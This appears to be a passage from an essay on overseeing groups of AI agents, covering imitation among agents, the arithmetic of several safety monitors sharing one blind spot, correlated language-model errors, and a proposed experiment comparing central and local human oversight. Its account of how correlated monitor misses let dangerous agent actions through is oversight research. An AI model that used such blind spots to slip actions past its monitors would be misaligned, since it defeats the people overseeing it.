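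A group without formal leaders may develop informal ones. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026), between 9 and 25 identical agents drew together on a shared canvas for about an hour. Some agents became leaders that others imitated, and the lead changed as new patterns appeared. The software ranked agents by how well they predicted the picture and showed everyone the ranking, which may have strengthened the effect. Auber treats the finding as preliminary. If it holds more widely, an overseer who counts 25 separate opinions in such a group may be counting the opinions of a few agents and their imitators.

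### Three monitors with the same blind spot

Both central and distributed oversight often rely on several checks to catch what a single check would miss. Suppose the firm uses three monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous actions get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses have a common cause, such as a kind of fraud absent from their training data. That cause lets 5% of dangerous actions through, and the monitors' other misses coincide so rarely that they add only about 0.01 percentage points. If the firm's agents attempt ten dangerous actions a day, one gets through every two days on average, instead of every 100.

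Adding a fourth monitor with the same blind spot would still leave about 5% of dangerous actions undetected. Adding a much worse monitor that missed 30% of dangerous actions, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce that to about 1.5%, or roughly one undetected action a week.

Engineers have learned this from physical accidents. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. They also cite the space shuttle Challenger. Managers allowed it to launch in cold weather partly because each joint in its booster rockets had a second seal, but when the first seal failed, the second failed too.

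Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time.

The firm needs to know how often a second monitor misses a dangerous action that the first has missed, which the 60% figure doesn't measure. It could find out by planting faults. The test should include the firm's human reviewers, since Anthropic's test of single commands suggested that people can miss the same things a classifier misses.

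Agents can also act alike because they receive the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents choosing between services. In some groups every agent received the same random number, and in others each received a different one. With two of the models tested, agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions, but the groups with different numbers used available capacity markedly better. The experiment did not test whether agents miss faults, but five local overseers who read the same misleading dashboard could similarly all make the same mistake at once.

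Splitting authority therefore does not by itself create independent checks. If every department bought the most popular monitor, they might all have the same blind spot, whereas a central office could choose monitors with different weaknesses. Local staff add independence when they have evidence that the monitors lack, such as the returned goods themselves.

### The comparison nobody has made

The evidence favours central control of some tasks. Someone has to look at the whole system, as the safety lead did, and set common priorities, as the release manager did. When a feedback loop runs at machine speed, a central authority also needs the power to pause everyone at once, although an automatic rule may have to trigger the pause. Central enforcement looks weakest when nobody can correct the enforcer. Local authority works better when a fault is unfamiliar and the people nearby have information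 that reports leave out. It is also useful for stopping a single dangerous action, provided that stopping is safe.

But none of these studies tested central and local human overseers on the same agents and faults, with the same resources. The accident studies compare organisations that differ in many ways, and the agent experiments used AI models in every role.

A direct test could use Perrow's two properties. Researchers would run copies of the firm's agents with payments that either go out immediately or wait a day, which varies the coupling. They would plant both familiar faults and new combinations of small faults, which varies how complex the interactions are. Equal numbers of people would oversee the agents under three arrangements:

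- a central desk that makes every decision;
- local staff who have full authority over their own department's agents;
- local staff who can stop an agent, with a central desk that sets the rules and decides when to restart it.

All three arrangements would use the same monitors, so that a shared blind spot could not be mistaken for an effect of authority. Testing the three arrangements under four conditions would require about 4,600 faults, at about 385 for each combination, as in the months-long trial described earlier. If one flag in 20 contained a planted fault and each flag took two minutes to review, 20 reviewers could finish in about four working weeks.

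If Perrow is right, the central desk should do best when payments are immediate and the faults are familiar, and local staff should do best when payments are delayed and the faults are new. Both should do badly when payments are immediate and the faults are new. If the mixed arrangement did well even then, that would support the high-reliability researchers' belief that authority can be central and local at once. If all three did badly until the firm delayed its payments, Leveson's advice to redesign the system would matter more than who was in charge.
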